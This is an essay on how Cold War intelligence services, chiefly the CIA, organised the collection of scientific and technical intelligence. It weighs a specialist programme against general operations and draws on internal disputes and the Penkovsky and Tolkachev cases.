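# Dedicated versus general-purpose collection of scientific and technical intelligence

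## What scientific and technical intelligence is, and who can be set to collect it

Scientific and technical intelligence is information about another party's research, weapons development and technology, however it is collected. Governments began to treat it as a separate subject during the Second World War, and intelligence officers then argued for decades about who should collect it. A service that wants to know what a foreign missile laboratory is building can send a physicist with a list of questions, or it can ask all its officers in the region to report anything they learn about the laboratory alongside their usual coverage of politics, troop movements and trade. A unit of such physicists, with its own tasks and the authority to collect, is a specialist programme. Officers who cover every subject make up general operations, and anything they learn about the laboratory while working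 on something else is a by-product. A government that wants to know what is happening inside the companies that train the most capable AI models faces much the same choice.

The main purpose of scientific and technical intelligence, writes the intelligence analyst Robert Clark in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, is to identify new enemy weapons and describe their characteristics, because analysts can then work out the enemy's tactics and strategy. A long-range missile that lands within a quarter of a nautical mile of its aim point is almost certainly meant for missile silos, while one accurate only to half a mile is probably meant for cities and factories. American planners knew the Soviet SA-2 anti-aircraft missile well, and on some B-52 raids over North Vietnam their countermeasures made it almost useless. They knew very little about the SA-6, and Israel lost large numbers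 of aircraft to Egyptian missile batteries in the 1973 war.

### From a question to an answer

Collection means gathering information, and analysis means working out what it means. A requirement is a written question that analysts ask collectors to answer. Tasking is assigning a requirement to a named collector or unit that must act on it. A requirement can appear in a guide that every collector receives without anyone being tasked to answer it.

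*Spy at Your Service* describes the process from the collector's side and divides it into research, requirements, reports and reaction (the analyst's evaluation of what came in). An analyst in Washington around 1960 who needed to know the accuracy of a new Soviet missile would start with research. Clark lists six places to look: photographs, intercepted signals, human sources, foreign publications, the results of American weapons work, and the laws of physics. If the answer was in none of them, the analyst would write a requirement.

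Just after the war, people in intelligence seldom used the word "requirement", according to Heffter in *A Fresh Look at Collection Requirements*, and many collectors and consumers believed that the information was easy to get. Analysts also had to learn how to write requirements. For most of the 1950s, the CIA's scientific analysts sent out long, general guides meant for every possible collector and not tailored to any of them. Weber (1972) says in *The Office of Scientific Intelligence, 1949-68* that the guides taught collectors something about the subject but took a long time to prepare and quickly went out of date. Many analysts wrote in highly technical language and did not separate what they wanted to know from what they already knew. By 1960–62 they were replacing the guides with specific requirements, each tailored to what a particular collector could do.

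Someone then has to choose the collector. Spies were only one option. *Guiding of Intelligence Collection* lists offices that interviewed people inside the United States, monitored foreign broadcasts, or bought publications and maps. It also lists defectors, German scientists back from the Soviet Union, trade fairs and international conferences. No central mechanism directed requirements to the right collector, so this was left to people such as the headquarters collection specialist described in *Views on Intelligence Collection*, who knew which sources might fill a given requirement.

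If the missile question went to the secret collectors, it passed to a headquarters desk, then to a station abroad, then to a case officer (an officer who recruits and runs secret sources), and then to a source who might know. The answer came back as a written report. The secret collectors had a rule against discussing their sources with outsiders, so the analyst judging the report might not know whether a statement about missile guidance came from an engineer or the engineer's driver. The analyst's evaluation went back to the collector, who could use it to decide whether the source was worth the trouble. Weber concedes that in twenty years nobody found a fully satisfactory way to provide these evaluations. Each collector wanted a different number of reports evaluated, at different intervals and by different criteria.

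### The offices

Scientific and technical intelligence first had its own post in 1939, when Britain put a physicist, R. V. Jones, into the intelligence branch of its Air Staff. The United States had no equivalent for most purposes. It learned about German radar and missiles chiefly from combat intelligence and captured equipment, and Weber describes the work as an offshoot of the bodies that ran American weapons research. The exception was the Manhattan Engineering District, the wartime atomic bomb project, which had its own foreign intelligence branch. In 1944–45 the project's leaders concluded that Army and Navy intelligence could not tell them enough about foreign atomic work, so they sponsored special operations by the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime spy agency, and posted a few officers overseas.

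After the war, the pressure for a permanent organization came from the people who used the intelligence. Vannevar Bush, who chaired the board that coordinated military research, complained in 1948 that the new CIA had never really begun to meet the board's needs. The CIA created the Office of Scientific Intelligence on 31 December 1948. According to the National Security Archive (2001), the office combined a small scientific branch of the CIA's analysts with a nuclear group that had worked among its secret collectors. The office began with 100 positions, many of them unfilled, and lasted until 1980.

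The CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence never won control of secret collection, although a later CIA overview describes it as an organisation that brought collectors and processors together. The Dulles Report, which three outsiders delivered to the National Security Council in January 1949, counted secret collection among the services that the CIA performed centrally for the whole government (CIA, *Index to the Dulles Report*). That job belonged to the Office of Special Operations, a forerunner of the Clandestine Service. In mid-1949 the scientific analysts estimated that the first Soviet atomic test would come no earlier than mid-1951, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Willard Machle, the scientific office's first head, blamed the collectors for supplying too little raw information and asked for a charter that covered collection as well as analysis. Both sides wrote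 white papers. In February 1950 the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, upheld the collectors' charter, and Machle resigned. From then on the scientific office wrote collection requirements and depended on others to meet them from secret sources.

The office's quarrel with the armed services was over analysis, and specifically over what "scientific" and "technical" meant. Its analysts had borrowed a British rule that scientific intelligence covered a weapon up to the prototype but not serial production. The Defense Department held that "scientific" meant basic science and "technical" meant applied science. Weapons are applied science, so this reading gave them to the services. A directive of August 1952 adopted the military view and left the office with basic science, non-military medicine, scientific resources and a share in atomic energy. Weber, who later ran the office and writes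 as its partisan, calls this "semantic skull-druggery". He also reports that its analysts kept studying weapons under the label of applied science, and in later years described this as keeping the services honest. According to the CIA, a directive of February 1959 restored a broader role for the office.

The Clandestine Service, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs secret human sources, was in a separate directorate from the analysts. Its head was the Deputy Director for Plans, a post Richard Bissell took in January 1959 and Richard Helms in February 1962. Below the Deputy Director, most of the power lay with the area divisions, each responsible for one region: Soviet Russia, Eastern Europe, Western Europe, the Near East, the Far East. A division chief planned the division's operations and decided who went where. Headquarters staffs worked across regions but mostly advised. One of them,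 the Foreign Intelligence Staff, contained the small Scientific Intelligence Group, which had its own operating authority only from 1962 to 1966.

The fullest account of these arrangements is the CIA's *History of the FI Scientific Intelligence Group* (1965). A former chief of the group wrote it, and describes the divisions' side from the point of view of someone who spent years arguing with them.

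### Subject and method

In 1959 the group began surveying what the divisions were doing to collect scientific information, but the phrase "S&T operations" caused confusion. The group used it to mean operations aimed at science. Case officers already used "technical operations" for a kind of tradecraft and "technical collection" for intercepting signals or photographing from the air. A division asked to count its "S&T operations" could not tell whether to count a recruited chemist or a radio receiver. Some officers, especially in the Soviet Russia and Eastern Europe divisions, rejected the category, saying that an operation was an operation whatever its subject.

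The chief of the Soviet Russia Division pressed for a decision in March 1961 with a long memorandum to Bissell that proposed new definitions. The Foreign Intelligence Staff suggested changes in April, and after several meetings Bissell issued new definitions in June. "Scientific operations" would now mean collection by any method "designed to satisfy requirements for scientific and technical intelligence". Work that relied on special instruments would be called technical collection, whatever its target. The new terms never fully caught on. According to the CIA history, the divisions often went back to the old phrase, though people accepted that it no longer covered instruments.

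The subject of intelligence is distinct from the method used to collect it. An engineer who describes a missile's guidance system to a case officer is a human source on a scientific subject. Intercepting a diplomatic message about a trade treaty is technical collection on a political and economic subject. Recording a missile's test signals with a radio receiver is technical collection on a scientific subject, so the two categories overlap in cases like this.

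### Four designs

An intelligence service can organise the collection of scientific information in four main ways. They differ in who decides what to ask, who can get the answer and who can judge its quality.

| Design | Who sets the questions | Who has access | Who judges the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General operations alone | Analysts write them; the area division decides which to pursue | Case officers and the sources they run on every subject | Analysts, from written reports |
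| Scientists advising general collectors | Analysts, with advisers who turn requirements into usable questions | The same case officers, sometimes with a visiting expert | Advisers can check early; analysts decide |
| Specialist unit with its own officers | Analysts, and the unit when it picks its own targets | The unit's technically trained officers | The unit as it writes its reports, then analysts |
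| Instrument system built for one question | Whoever commissions it, largely at the design stage | A sensor | Specialists who can read the data |

When there are only general operations, a question about missile accuracy competes with every other requirement the division holds. The analyst can press for it but cannot order a case officer to take it up.

Using advisers does not change that chain of command. Between 1960 and mid-1962 the CIA's advisers commented on the divisions' draft plans, studied targets for divisions that had no experienced officer in the field, and helped to train case officers. Advisers can also be sent temporarily. A senior officer speaking for the Soviet Russia Division thought headquarters should send out a scientist when a case abroad needed one, just for that case.

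A specialist unit handles more of the collection process. Under the plan that Helms approved in September 1962, one group of officers was to master the requirements, choose which foreign scientists to cultivate, run the operations and write the reports. The Manhattan Project's wartime intelligence effort was partly specialized in this way. Its staff knew exactly what they wanted to ask, but they relied on the Office of Strategic Services for much of their access.

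Instruments can gather intelligence without anyone having to recruit a source. In 1958 the CIA wanted to know how powerful a Soviet radar called Bar Lock was. As the National Security Archive recounts, it fitted measuring equipment into a C-119 transport aircraft and flew it past the radars in East Germany, along the air corridors to Berlin, on what looked like supply runs. Few collection systems keep to such a narrow purpose. The U-2 aircraft, which first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and the CORONA satellite, which first returned film in August 1960, photographed whatever lay below and so could serve many customers. Their use had to be rationed, and from September 1961 the office that oversaw such flights followed priorities set by the United States Intelligence Board, a committee of the intelligence agencies.

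Data collected by an instrument can be harder to judge than a spy's report. Soviet engineers fitted test missiles with sensors that radioed their readings to the ground, and American stations recorded the signals. The CIA overview explains that American analysts, unlike the Soviet engineers, had to work out what each of the hundreds of traces measured, such as fuel flow, before they could use it to learn about the missile. Scientific analysts were therefore involved early in the development of collection systems. Weber describes the office's physicists, mathematicians and electronics engineers reviewing proposed systems and visiting the contractors who developed them, which gave them more influence than they ever had over the recruiting of agents.

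A government can run several of these designs at once. In 1960 the CIA had divisions running agents, a few scientific advisers at headquarters, and cameras on aircraft and satellites. People disagreed about human sources and about whether the divisions should keep scientific collection to themselves or share it with a unit of specialists, but hardly anyone disputed the value of the cameras.

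## The case for a specialist programme with its own tasks

Calls for a specialist collector slightly predate the CIA's scientific office. Weber reports that in November 1948 the Eberstadt Committee, which was reviewing how the US organised its national security, asked for one capable unit to "collect, collate and evaluate" scientific and medical intelligence. The CIA instead created an office to evaluate the intelligence and left secret collection where it was. In the CIA's *Management Staff Study of the Office of Scientific Intelligence* (1950), a departing official, probably Machle, complained that the CIA could not fit collection to analysts' needs or make collectors meet their responsibilities.

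Herbert Scoville, who headed the office until 1962, was still making this complaint ten years later. He spoke as a customer, since his analysts would use any extra information while another part of the CIA would have to find the officers to collect it. That made him a better judge of the shortage than of how the collectors should organise themselves.

### The Inspector General's two surveys

The CIA already had a unit somewhat like the one the Eberstadt Committee wanted. Through most of the 1950s the Scientific Operations Branch, which became the Scientific Intelligence Group in 1960, recruited contacts and ran its own operations from inside the Foreign Intelligence Staff. The CIA's Inspector General began a survey of that staff in summer 1958 and reported in February 1959. He made 23 recommendations about the branch, including that it leave operations altogether, and Bissell accepted 21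 of them.

According to the CIA history, he found two major faults. The branch did not understand that its main job was to guide other people's operations, and it had no plan for how the whole Clandestine Service should collect scientific information. He wrote that it kept "jumping from one activity to another" when it should have been surveying the overall effort and proposing corrections. Running its own operations had made it look to the area divisions like "a malevolent staff competitor". Its relations with Scoville's office were among the worst in the CIA.

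The Inspector General had become more radical by July 1959, when he finished another survey of Bissell's directorate. He wrote that the Clandestine Service "must break the conventional case officer-agent approach". He proposed merging the branch with the Technical Services Staff, whose scientists and engineers did research and development to support operations. These specialists knew little about operations, and the branch had too few trained scientists, so each could supply what the other lacked. The merged unit would look for gaps in scientific collection and work out how to fill them. The chief of the Foreign Intelligence Staff objected that the branch had only just reorganised itself, and the merger never happened.

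Later supporters of a specialist programme could fairly cite the Inspector General on the lack of a plan and the shortage of scientists. But he offers little support for a unit with its own agents, because he had seen such a unit at work and wanted to stop it.

### A high priority and little effort

The specialists' main argument was that officers who cover every subject tend to spend their time reporting what is easiest to get, and political news is usually easier to get than a missile design. Scientific information can then rank near the top of Washington's list of priorities without anyone abroad working on it.

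In the spring of 1960 the Scientific Intelligence Group read the draft annual plans of the Soviet Russia, Far East and Eastern Europe divisions. It found no specific plans for operations against the highest-priority scientific targets in the Soviet Union and China. The instructions for writing the plans had not called for any.

Scoville's office had meanwhile tried to improve the guidance given to case officers by preparing detailed "Collection Aids", including one on the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. In June 1960 Scoville told Bissell that he saw no collection effort to match this work. The Western and Eastern European divisions made some use of the material but had no early results, and the response elsewhere was limited.

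In August 1960 Scoville wrote a long memorandum, addressed to the Director, warning that the future of secret scientific collection was "very dim" unless the CIA tried "serious new approaches". He described the Clandestine Service's response so far as slow, bureaucratic and piecemeal. The CIA history contradicts itself on whether the Director saw the memorandum. In one passage Bissell forwarded it in October, but in another he decided to keep it and settle the matter in conference.

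Bissell met Scoville in December, and in January 1961 he sent the Foreign Intelligence Staff six pages of his views. He conceded the main charge, writing that if anyone could measure the hours, they would probably show that science was getting a smaller share of effort than its priority deserved. Meanwhile the service was producing a large volume of political intelligence that he called "low grade ore". This is the best evidence for the specialists' argument, because Bissell was criticising his own officers. But it is still his impression, since nobody had measured the hours, and it concerns effort rather than how much information the CIA missed.

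Bissell wanted more case officers with some scientific background, and he wanted every officer to know how seriously he took the priority, but he did not conclude that he needed a separate unit. A month later he approved a Scientific Operations Program that the group had drafted. It set collection objectives for each region and recommended how many full-time scientific case officers each division should have. According to the history's author, who had helped to run the programme and was disappointed in it, the divisions responded mostly by changing their bookkeeping. By November 1961 they were reporting more part-time work on science, but fewer officers were assigned to it full time.

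The CIA had tried better requirements, a stated priority and an advisory programme, but none of them had got many officers working on scientific targets. Someone needed the authority to order a case officer to spend the year on missile scientists. Bissell could have ordered any division chief to make such an assignment, but he spent much of 1961 on the Bay of Pigs invasion and its aftermath. The experience is a good argument for reserving officers for scientific work, but a weaker one for taking them away from the divisions, because nobody had yet tried compelling the divisions to reserve them.

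### Scoville's three demands

Pressure then came from the White House. In October 1961 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, reported that some of the agencies' efforts on Soviet science were "piecemeal" and not fully coordinated, and that they made too little use of the scientific talent available. The CIA's *Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (1962) reproduces the board's text. General Balmer, an assistant to the Director, was assigned to look into this.

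On 13 December 1961 Scoville sent Balmer a second memorandum, with three demands:

- a policy decision to create a programme that would task each part of the Clandestine Service in "an orchestrated worldwide collection effort"
- officers dedicated to carrying out those tasks
- whatever changes in the command structure, and whatever technically qualified staff, the tasks turned out to need.

The Foreign Intelligence Staff proposed giving a central unit its own operations, whereas Scoville did not ask for a new unit with its own agents. Under a programme that tasks every component, the divisions would keep their agents, and the dedicated officers could work in the divisions too. Only his last demand concerned the chain of command, and he did not say what should change.

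Balmer's draft report, the United States Intelligence Board's *Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (1962), largely supported Scoville. It rated coverage of basic Soviet science as reasonably adequate. The serious gap was in coverage of how the Soviet Union planned, researched and designed its weapons. Open publications and instruments were unlikely to reveal this, and secret sources had not yet produced anything significant about it. The draft therefore recommended a long-range programme of secret collection.

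Scoville had a hand in all three endorsements, from the advisory board, the White House and Balmer, so they were not independent. At his suggestion, a member of the advisory board met officers of the Clandestine Service in July 1961 to discuss the collection problem. A former officer of Scoville's collection staff worked on Balmer's inquiry, and the history's author had little doubt that Scoville's persistence had brought about the inquiry.

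Scoville's own office also thought it was short of qualified analysts. His successor, Albert Wheelon, commented on Balmer's draft in June 1962 in a memorandum of the same title, the CIA's *Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (1962). He wrote that because of this shortage, the office continued to want a much larger share of effort for analysis relative to collection. An office can want more of both, but extra reports are worth less if nobody has time to read them.

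### Scientists who cross regions

Helms was more willing than Bissell to consider a central unit. In April 1962 the deputy chief of the Foreign Intelligence Staff, whose name the CIA has deleted, proposed a group that would direct every operation capable of producing scientific information and have a permanent corps of its own officers. Thomas Karamessines, Helms's deputy, found this too ambitious. The deputy chief returned in August with an assurance that the group would add to the divisions' work without replacing it. On 20 September he submitted a staff study, which Helms approved the same day.

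Helms had a practical reason to agree to the staff's proposals. Balmer's draft had required the CIA to "develop and carry out" a long-range programme, which implied that it did not have one. Helms insisted on "continue and emphasize" instead. The deputy chief had warned in July that the CIA could not defend the claim that it already had a programme unless it put the proposals into effect.

The study's central claim was that the "simple addition of manpower to present efforts of area divisions" would not be enough. The divisions were organised by region, but scientists' contacts cross regions. A Soviet physicist might spend a year at a Western laboratory, meet colleagues at a congress in another country and write to an American in the same field. The person best placed to get to know him could be in any of these places. A division chief has little reason to spend years on a contact whose usefulness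 lies in another region.

The Western Europe Division once acted on this reasoning itself. One of its agents, a mechanical engineer, had built up contacts among scientists of several nationalities over many years. Because the contacts ranged so widely, the division handed direction of the case to the Scientific Intelligence Group.

The argument is much weaker for Soviet scientists, who were the study's main concern. The Soviet Russia Division already had authority over Soviet targets, and an instruction of January 1964 specified that this included recruiting Soviet citizens anywhere in the world. One office was therefore responsible for following a Soviet physicist from Moscow to a Western laboratory, and a central scientific group would add a second office with a claim on the same man. The regional problem was greater for subjects spread over many countries. David Murphy, who became chief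 of the Soviet Russia Division in 1963 and was the scientific group's most determined opponent, accepted in 1965 that the group might help other divisions to cover nuclear proliferation.

### Contacts that take years

The study also called for sustained work by trained specialists to assess foreign scientists and decide whom to approach. A scientist with access to secret work rarely has a reason to talk to a stranger from an embassy, though he may talk to someone in his own field whom he has known for years. Such contacts produce few reports at first, so an office under pressure for results is likely to drop them. The specialists wanted officers whom nobody could reassign to the next crisis.

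This argument requires protected time. A central unit is one way to provide it, but a division chief could also set aside a few officers for several years if the Deputy Director told him to. Patience did not guarantee results either. The mechanical engineer had been on the payroll since 1948. By the mid-1960s he was writing many reports, often without much focus, and his contacts had led to few important recruitments. The Western Europe Division began to ask whether he was worth the money.

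### The scientist as intelligence officer

The most distinctive proposal was a new kind of officer with real scientific credentials and a long-term commitment to secret work. A few of these officers would live abroad as working scientists, report what they learned firsthand, and take direction from headquarters without any contact with the local CIA station.

Technically trained collectors were wanted because they could question a source better. Suppose an engineer mentions that a missile's guidance system drifts in flight. A case officer without technical training writes this down and sends it off. A physicist asks how far it drifts and after how many seconds, and can tell from the answer whether the engineer has worked on the system or only heard about it. An analyst in Washington could send the same questions, but the source might have gone home before they reached him.

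The group tried the idea once, with a young physicist who had a master's degree and five years at General Electric. In September 1963 the CIA sent him and his family abroad, where he was to take a doctorate and settle into the country's scientific life. His supervisor at headquarters was a nuclear physicist who had done this kind of work in the late 1950s. By 1965 the young man had a temporary job at a large company with classified government contracts, and he reported on the company's progress with lasers. Analysts rated his information well.

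He received his doctorate in March 1966, but the company did not make him an acceptable permanent offer, and the CIA could not find him another suitable post overseas. In June 1967 he resigned for a job that paid far more than his government grade. The history raises the possibility that the CIA may have given him too much scientific training before he had learned to be an intelligence officer. A person good enough to pass as a working scientist could usually earn more as a scientist than as an intelligence officer. The United States Intelligence Board's *Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (December 1962), a revised version of Balmer's assessment, had already described recruiting and keeping competent scientists as a problem for the whole government.

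The deputy chief kept pressing the proposal after he left the staff. In December 1965 he sent the new Deputy Director for Plans, Desmond Fitzgerald, a paper called "The Case for the Scientist-Case Officer". He wrote that if the programme had strong support, its detractors would come to "recognize its value and recant". Fitzgerald was not persuaded. He thought good scientists were unlikely to last long in operations.

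A service that wants someone inside a foreign laboratory has to recruit a scientist and find a supervisor who understands the work, because training cannot turn a case officer into a plausible laser physicist. A service can still get much of the benefit of a specialist programme without a separate command, by training case officers to ask better questions or sending an expert to the important meetings. Even in its specialist unit, the CIA did not always treat scientific knowledge as essential. When Karamessines chose a new chief for the unit in December 1958, the man pointed out that he had no scientific training, and Karamessines replied that operational experience mattered more. Borrowing experts proved difficult, however. Bissell wanted the scientific office and the Clandestine Service to exchange officers regularly, but neither would spare its people, and the CIA had dropped the idea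 by the end of 1961.

### Someone to answer for the gaps

When every division collects a little scientific information, no division chief is accountable for a particular question that goes unanswered for years. The Inspector General wanted one office to survey the whole effort and propose corrections. Scoville went further and wanted a programme that assigned tasks, so that a division would be accountable for specific work. In June 1962, Wheelon applied similar reasoning to instruments, writing that major technical collection projects worked only if "both the responsibility and the necessary funds are vested in one person".

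In the autumn of 1965, Fitzgerald asked the new deputy chief of the Foreign Intelligence Staff, whose name the CIA has also deleted, to examine the question. The deputy chief consulted the divisions and concluded that scientific collection needed a "measure of central management interest and direction" from a specialised unit. He added that the CIA had acquired this expertise at great expense and should not use it only for occasional staff chores. He had taken no part in the earlier disputes, but he belonged to the staff that housed the unit.

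This is the specialists' strongest argument for central authority, but it supports authority only over tasks. Someone must be able to assign a question to a division, check what the division did about it and report a failure to a superior who will act. The central office can do this without running agents, and running them could make the job harder, because a unit that competes with the divisions for the same scientists will have trouble getting the divisions to describe their operations candidly. The Inspector General described much the same problem in 1959.

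Under the 1962 staff study, one group was to guide and coordinate all scientific operations and also "perform operational tasks as required". The study's author deliberately left that phrase ambiguous so that the group could decide for itself what was required. The study did not settle who would prevail when the group and the Soviet Russia Division both wanted to approach the same physicist. The deputy chief told Karamessines that the two would deal with each other as "cooperating elements", without contention "over rights and prerogatives". Such disputes contributed to the group's loss of operating authority in March 1966.

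## The case for relying on general operations

The Soviet Russia Division never accepted that scientific secrets needed their own kind of operation. The Soviet government guarded its missile designs as closely as its diplomatic plans, and a foreign service could often learn about either only from a person with access. Finding such a person and working with him safely took knowledge of the Soviet Union and skill in recruitment. An officer with those skills could learn enough science to handle a scientific case. Bissell partly agreed, writing in January 1961 that an officer collecting scientific information had to be a good operator first and a scientist second.

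The CIA history quotes the division's memoranda often enough for a reader to follow the argument, but its author, the division's old opponent, chose the quotations.

### Recruited sources and scraps

The division had a low opinion of by-product reporting, even though its saying that "an operation was an operation" sounds like a defence of it. According to the CIA history, the division's officers were convinced that scientific information was usually worthless if it came from casual conversation or as a by-product of an operation aimed at recruiting someone. They wanted the Clandestine Service to put its main effort into recruiting Soviet citizens who had access to classified information and would work under its control.

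A well-placed source, such as a colonel in Moscow, might know about missiles, war plans and quarrels among the leadership, so the officer recruiting him did not have to decide beforehand whether he was a scientific or a political source. The division did not plan separately for economic or military intelligence either. It maintained that it had been pursuing Soviet weapons technology all along, and that the CIA was short of officers who knew the Soviet Union, not officers who knew science. It could cite a September 1959 order in which Bissell told every division to expand its work against the Soviet Union and to send officers to the Soviet Russia Division for training.

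A 1961 dispute shows the kind of casual reporting that the division's officers dismissed. Headquarters had asked a station in the Near East Division to give scientists travelling to the Soviet Union lists of things to find out. The title of a memorandum suggests that the scientists were Indian. The station complained that it got very little from them, and that the CIA's open collectors could have asked the same questions. The Soviet Russia Division had issued these requirements itself, partly at the prompting of the Scientific Intelligence Group. It is easy to believe that the station learned little, since a visiting scientist mostly hears what his hosts are willing to tell him.

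By 1961, the Soviet Russia Division was spreading its doctrine to every region through written dispatches and travelling officers. The Western Europe Division was ready to use its many contacts in allied intelligence services for more scientific collection, but held back because the Soviet Russia Division discouraged relying on them. The Soviet Russia Division also dismissed scientists from the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies, on the grounds that they had no access to important Soviet military research. The history argues that the CIA could have done both, with some officers recruiting Soviet sources and others gathering what they could from people within reach. The division's low opinion of casual reporting may have been right, but it was a weak reason to stop another division from using contacts it already had.

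### The trouble with a second set of officers

The division's chief, whose name the CIA has deleted, told Bissell in early 1961 that he found it hard to see how full-time scientific officers could be used efficiently in an average posting. An officer abroad cannot control when Soviet engineers turn up, so one who may work only on scientific targets could wait months for one while his colleagues are busy with other cases. The chief preferred to teach all his officers enough science to recognise an opportunity. Bissell still wanted full-time specialists, but he agreed with the rest of the chief's comments and suggested circulating them as guidance. In May the two sides compromised, agreeing that the Soviet Russia Division would ask other divisions to assign more officers to Soviet operations, some of them as scientific specialists.

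Whether the chief's objection holds depends on the posting. Some Near East Division officers were already spending almost all their time on scientific requirements, so at least one place had enough of this work to occupy an officer. An officer in a capital with few Soviet visitors would have had much less to do.

The division also objected to giving two offices authority over the same Soviet citizens. In January 1963 its chief warned that a scientific unit competing with the division would cause "additional confusion" and scatter the officers who were producing results. Two offices that approach the same man, or two colleagues, can spoil each other's work, and every extra contact gives the KGB, the Soviet security service, another chance to detect the operation.

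In November 1964 the Scientific Intelligence Group planned to approach a Soviet researcher at a university through a young professor in the same field. It asked the CIA's liaison staff to inform the FBI and sent copies of the request to the two divisions concerned. Both divisions immediately complained that the request should have gone through them and argued that an agreement with the FBI prohibited such operations. The FBI had no objection and asked only to be kept informed. The incident supports the division's prediction of confusion but not its prediction of exposure, because the group had told everyone involved before it acted. A rule about who decides when two offices are interested in the same person would have solved much of the problem.

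David Murphy, who by then headed the division, raised a further objection in his August 1965 memorandum on restricting the group. He called its method "a random, shotgun approach to Soviet scientists". He wrote that its go-betweens were too often American scientists without enough training, and he feared a public scandal. He attached a paper on what the CIA called a Soviet bloc "defamation campaign". The history's author rejects this picture of the group but concedes that the young professor had no training in assessing people. An amateur who asks too many questions can alarm the person he is supposed to befriend, or alert that person's security officer. Murphy's criticism applies much less to a scientist whom the CIA has trained for secret work, such as the physicist it sent abroad in 1963.

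Murphy's own arrangements also weaken the claim that an operation is the same whatever its subject, because he wanted specialists as long as the division commanded them. Soon after he took over the division in September 1963, he set up a scientific unit inside it. A notice of February 1964 assigned the unit to learn about Soviet weapons still being planned and developed. It was to concentrate on Soviet scientists who lived abroad for long periods or travelled often, and on Soviet intelligence officers who collected Western technology. A year later Murphy asked the CIA's scientific directorate for continuing support for this work.

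### Oleg Penkovsky

A dedicated collection programme depends on somebody being able to choose the right targets in advance. The division argued that many of the best opportunities come without warning, and that a service does better to keep officers who know the Soviet Union ready to act on them. Its best evidence for this view came during the dispute.

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence (the GRU), decided in 1960 to offer his services to the West, but had great difficulty finding anyone to accept. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) recounts that he gave letters to two American students, a British businessman and a Canadian businessman over several months. He finally got through with the help of Greville Wynne, another British businessman. The CIA was poorly placed to hear from him because it had "no station to speak of" in Moscow that summer,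 according to Weiner in *The spy who loved us*.

The CIA and MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, ran Penkovsky together for a little over a year. His handlers held all their substantive meetings with him in the West, when he travelled with Soviet delegations. In Moscow he passed them film. One of his contacts was a British intelligence officer's wife, who often took her children to the park. According to InsideHook's *Russian Spy Played Key Role in Cuban Missile Crisis*, he would give her a small box of sweets for the children with a tiny camera inside. According to the International Spy Museum's *Oleg Penkovsky's Lead Film Canister*, he copied hundreds of classified military documents with a miniature Minox camera. His film canister was made of lead so that the Soviet authorities could not irradiate it to see what it held. InsideHook puts his total output at about 10,000 pages.

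The documents covered much more than science. Royden lists Soviet political and military plans and intentions, and how Soviet forces deployed and operated their missiles. Penkovsky also reported that the Soviet long-range missile programme was weak, at a time when many Americans believed it was ahead of their own. *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces*, by Bird and Bird, has a chapter on his part in the Berlin crisis and on Soviet bloc preparations for military operations there.

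Penkovsky's material was most useful in October 1962, when American aircraft photographed missile sites under construction in Cuba. He had supplied Soviet missile manuals, and analysts could compare the equipment in the photographs with the manuals. Duns reports in *The Slow Drip Of History* that Ray Cline, the CIA's senior analyst, later said this let the agency follow the missiles' installation "by the hour". The Soviet Union shot Penkovsky in 1963, according to the introduction to the CIA's *Lt. Col. Oleg Penkovsky*, a collection of declassified documents. A 1976 CIA paper called him the most valuable agent in the agency's history.

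Penkovsky closely matched the kind of source the division had described. He had wide access to secrets, he reported on several subjects, and no scientific programme had sought him out. He was supplying intelligence while Scoville was complaining, and the CIA history suggests that his results help to explain why Bissell reacted so mildly to Scoville's demands of December 1961. Murphy later pointed out that the scientific unit's supporters had not known the full details of the case and so might have thought the division was doing nothing about Soviet science. The CIA history denies that they thought this. Secrecy still helped the division, because its critics could not examine its best example.

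It is hard to tell how far scientific specialists shaped what Penkovsky delivered. His handlers had time to put analysts' questions to him when they met in the West, but much of his output was documents that a colonel in military intelligence could find and photograph. The specialists' contribution to analysis is clearer, because a missile manual could help to identify a site in Cuba only if somebody knew how to interpret both the manual and the photographs of the site.

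General Balmer's draft report identified a gap in intelligence on weapons research and design while Penkovsky was still reporting, and Penkovsky did not close it. Balmer's staff may not have known about him, but his best-known reporting was on missiles that Soviet forces already had, and the analysts were asking about missiles still being designed.

### Adolf Tolkachev

The CIA got a lot of that kind of information from Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer who designed radar systems at a military research institute in Moscow. He too volunteered. His wife's mother had been executed in 1938 and his wife's father had spent years in a labour camp, and he described himself as "a dissident at heart".

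Royden, a retired CIA officer who used the agency's operational files, describes how long the CIA took to accept Tolkachev. In January 1977 Tolkachev walked up to a car with American plates at a Moscow petrol station and handed a note to the driver, who happened to be the local CIA chief. CIA headquarters decided not to reply because the KGB often sent out false volunteers to identify and expel CIA officers, several other operations were about to begin, and the new American Secretary of State was due to visit. Tolkachev approached the chief three more times by May, banging on his car the last time, and got no answer.

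In December Tolkachev sent two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. CIA evaluators found them very interesting but not damaging enough to the Soviet Union to justify the risk of a meeting, and headquarters refused again in January 1978. In February the Pentagon happened to tell the CIA in a memorandum that it badly wanted intelligence on Soviet aircraft electronics and weapons control systems, which was what Tolkachev was offering. He approached the new CIA chief that month with more information. Headquarters then agreed to contact him, and on 5 March a Russian-speaking case officer, John Guilsher, reached him by telephone.

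Running the case took the same skills that the Soviet Russia Division had valued. Before one meeting, Guilsher entered the American embassy as a dinner guest and left disguised as a Russian worker, after eating a lot of garlic and splashing himself with vodka. Other officers evaded KGB surveillance cars by jumping out of their own car just after a turn, while the driver raised a pop-up dummy in the empty seat. Early meetings lasted 15 to 40 minutes, usually on foot, which left no time for a technical interview. Tolkachev did not need one, because he brought 91 pages of handwritten notes to the first meeting, on New Year's Day 1979, with formulas, diagrams and drawings of oscilloscope displays. A scientifically trained case officer adds much less when the source is an expert who can write everything down than when the source only half understands what he has seen.

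The CIA sent Tolkachev analysts' questions in writing, first in a package it left for him in August 1978 and again when he first met Guilsher. In June 1980 Tolkachev wrote to the Director of Central Intelligence that he could not answer many of these questions from the papers he normally saw. He had to borrow documents outside his own work from the institute's library, and he needed written permission for any that belonged to other organisations. Each loan was recorded on a card under his name. He warned that if the KGB ever suspected a leak, these records would lead straight to him. The CIA forged a clean card, and he swapped it for the real one in March 1981.

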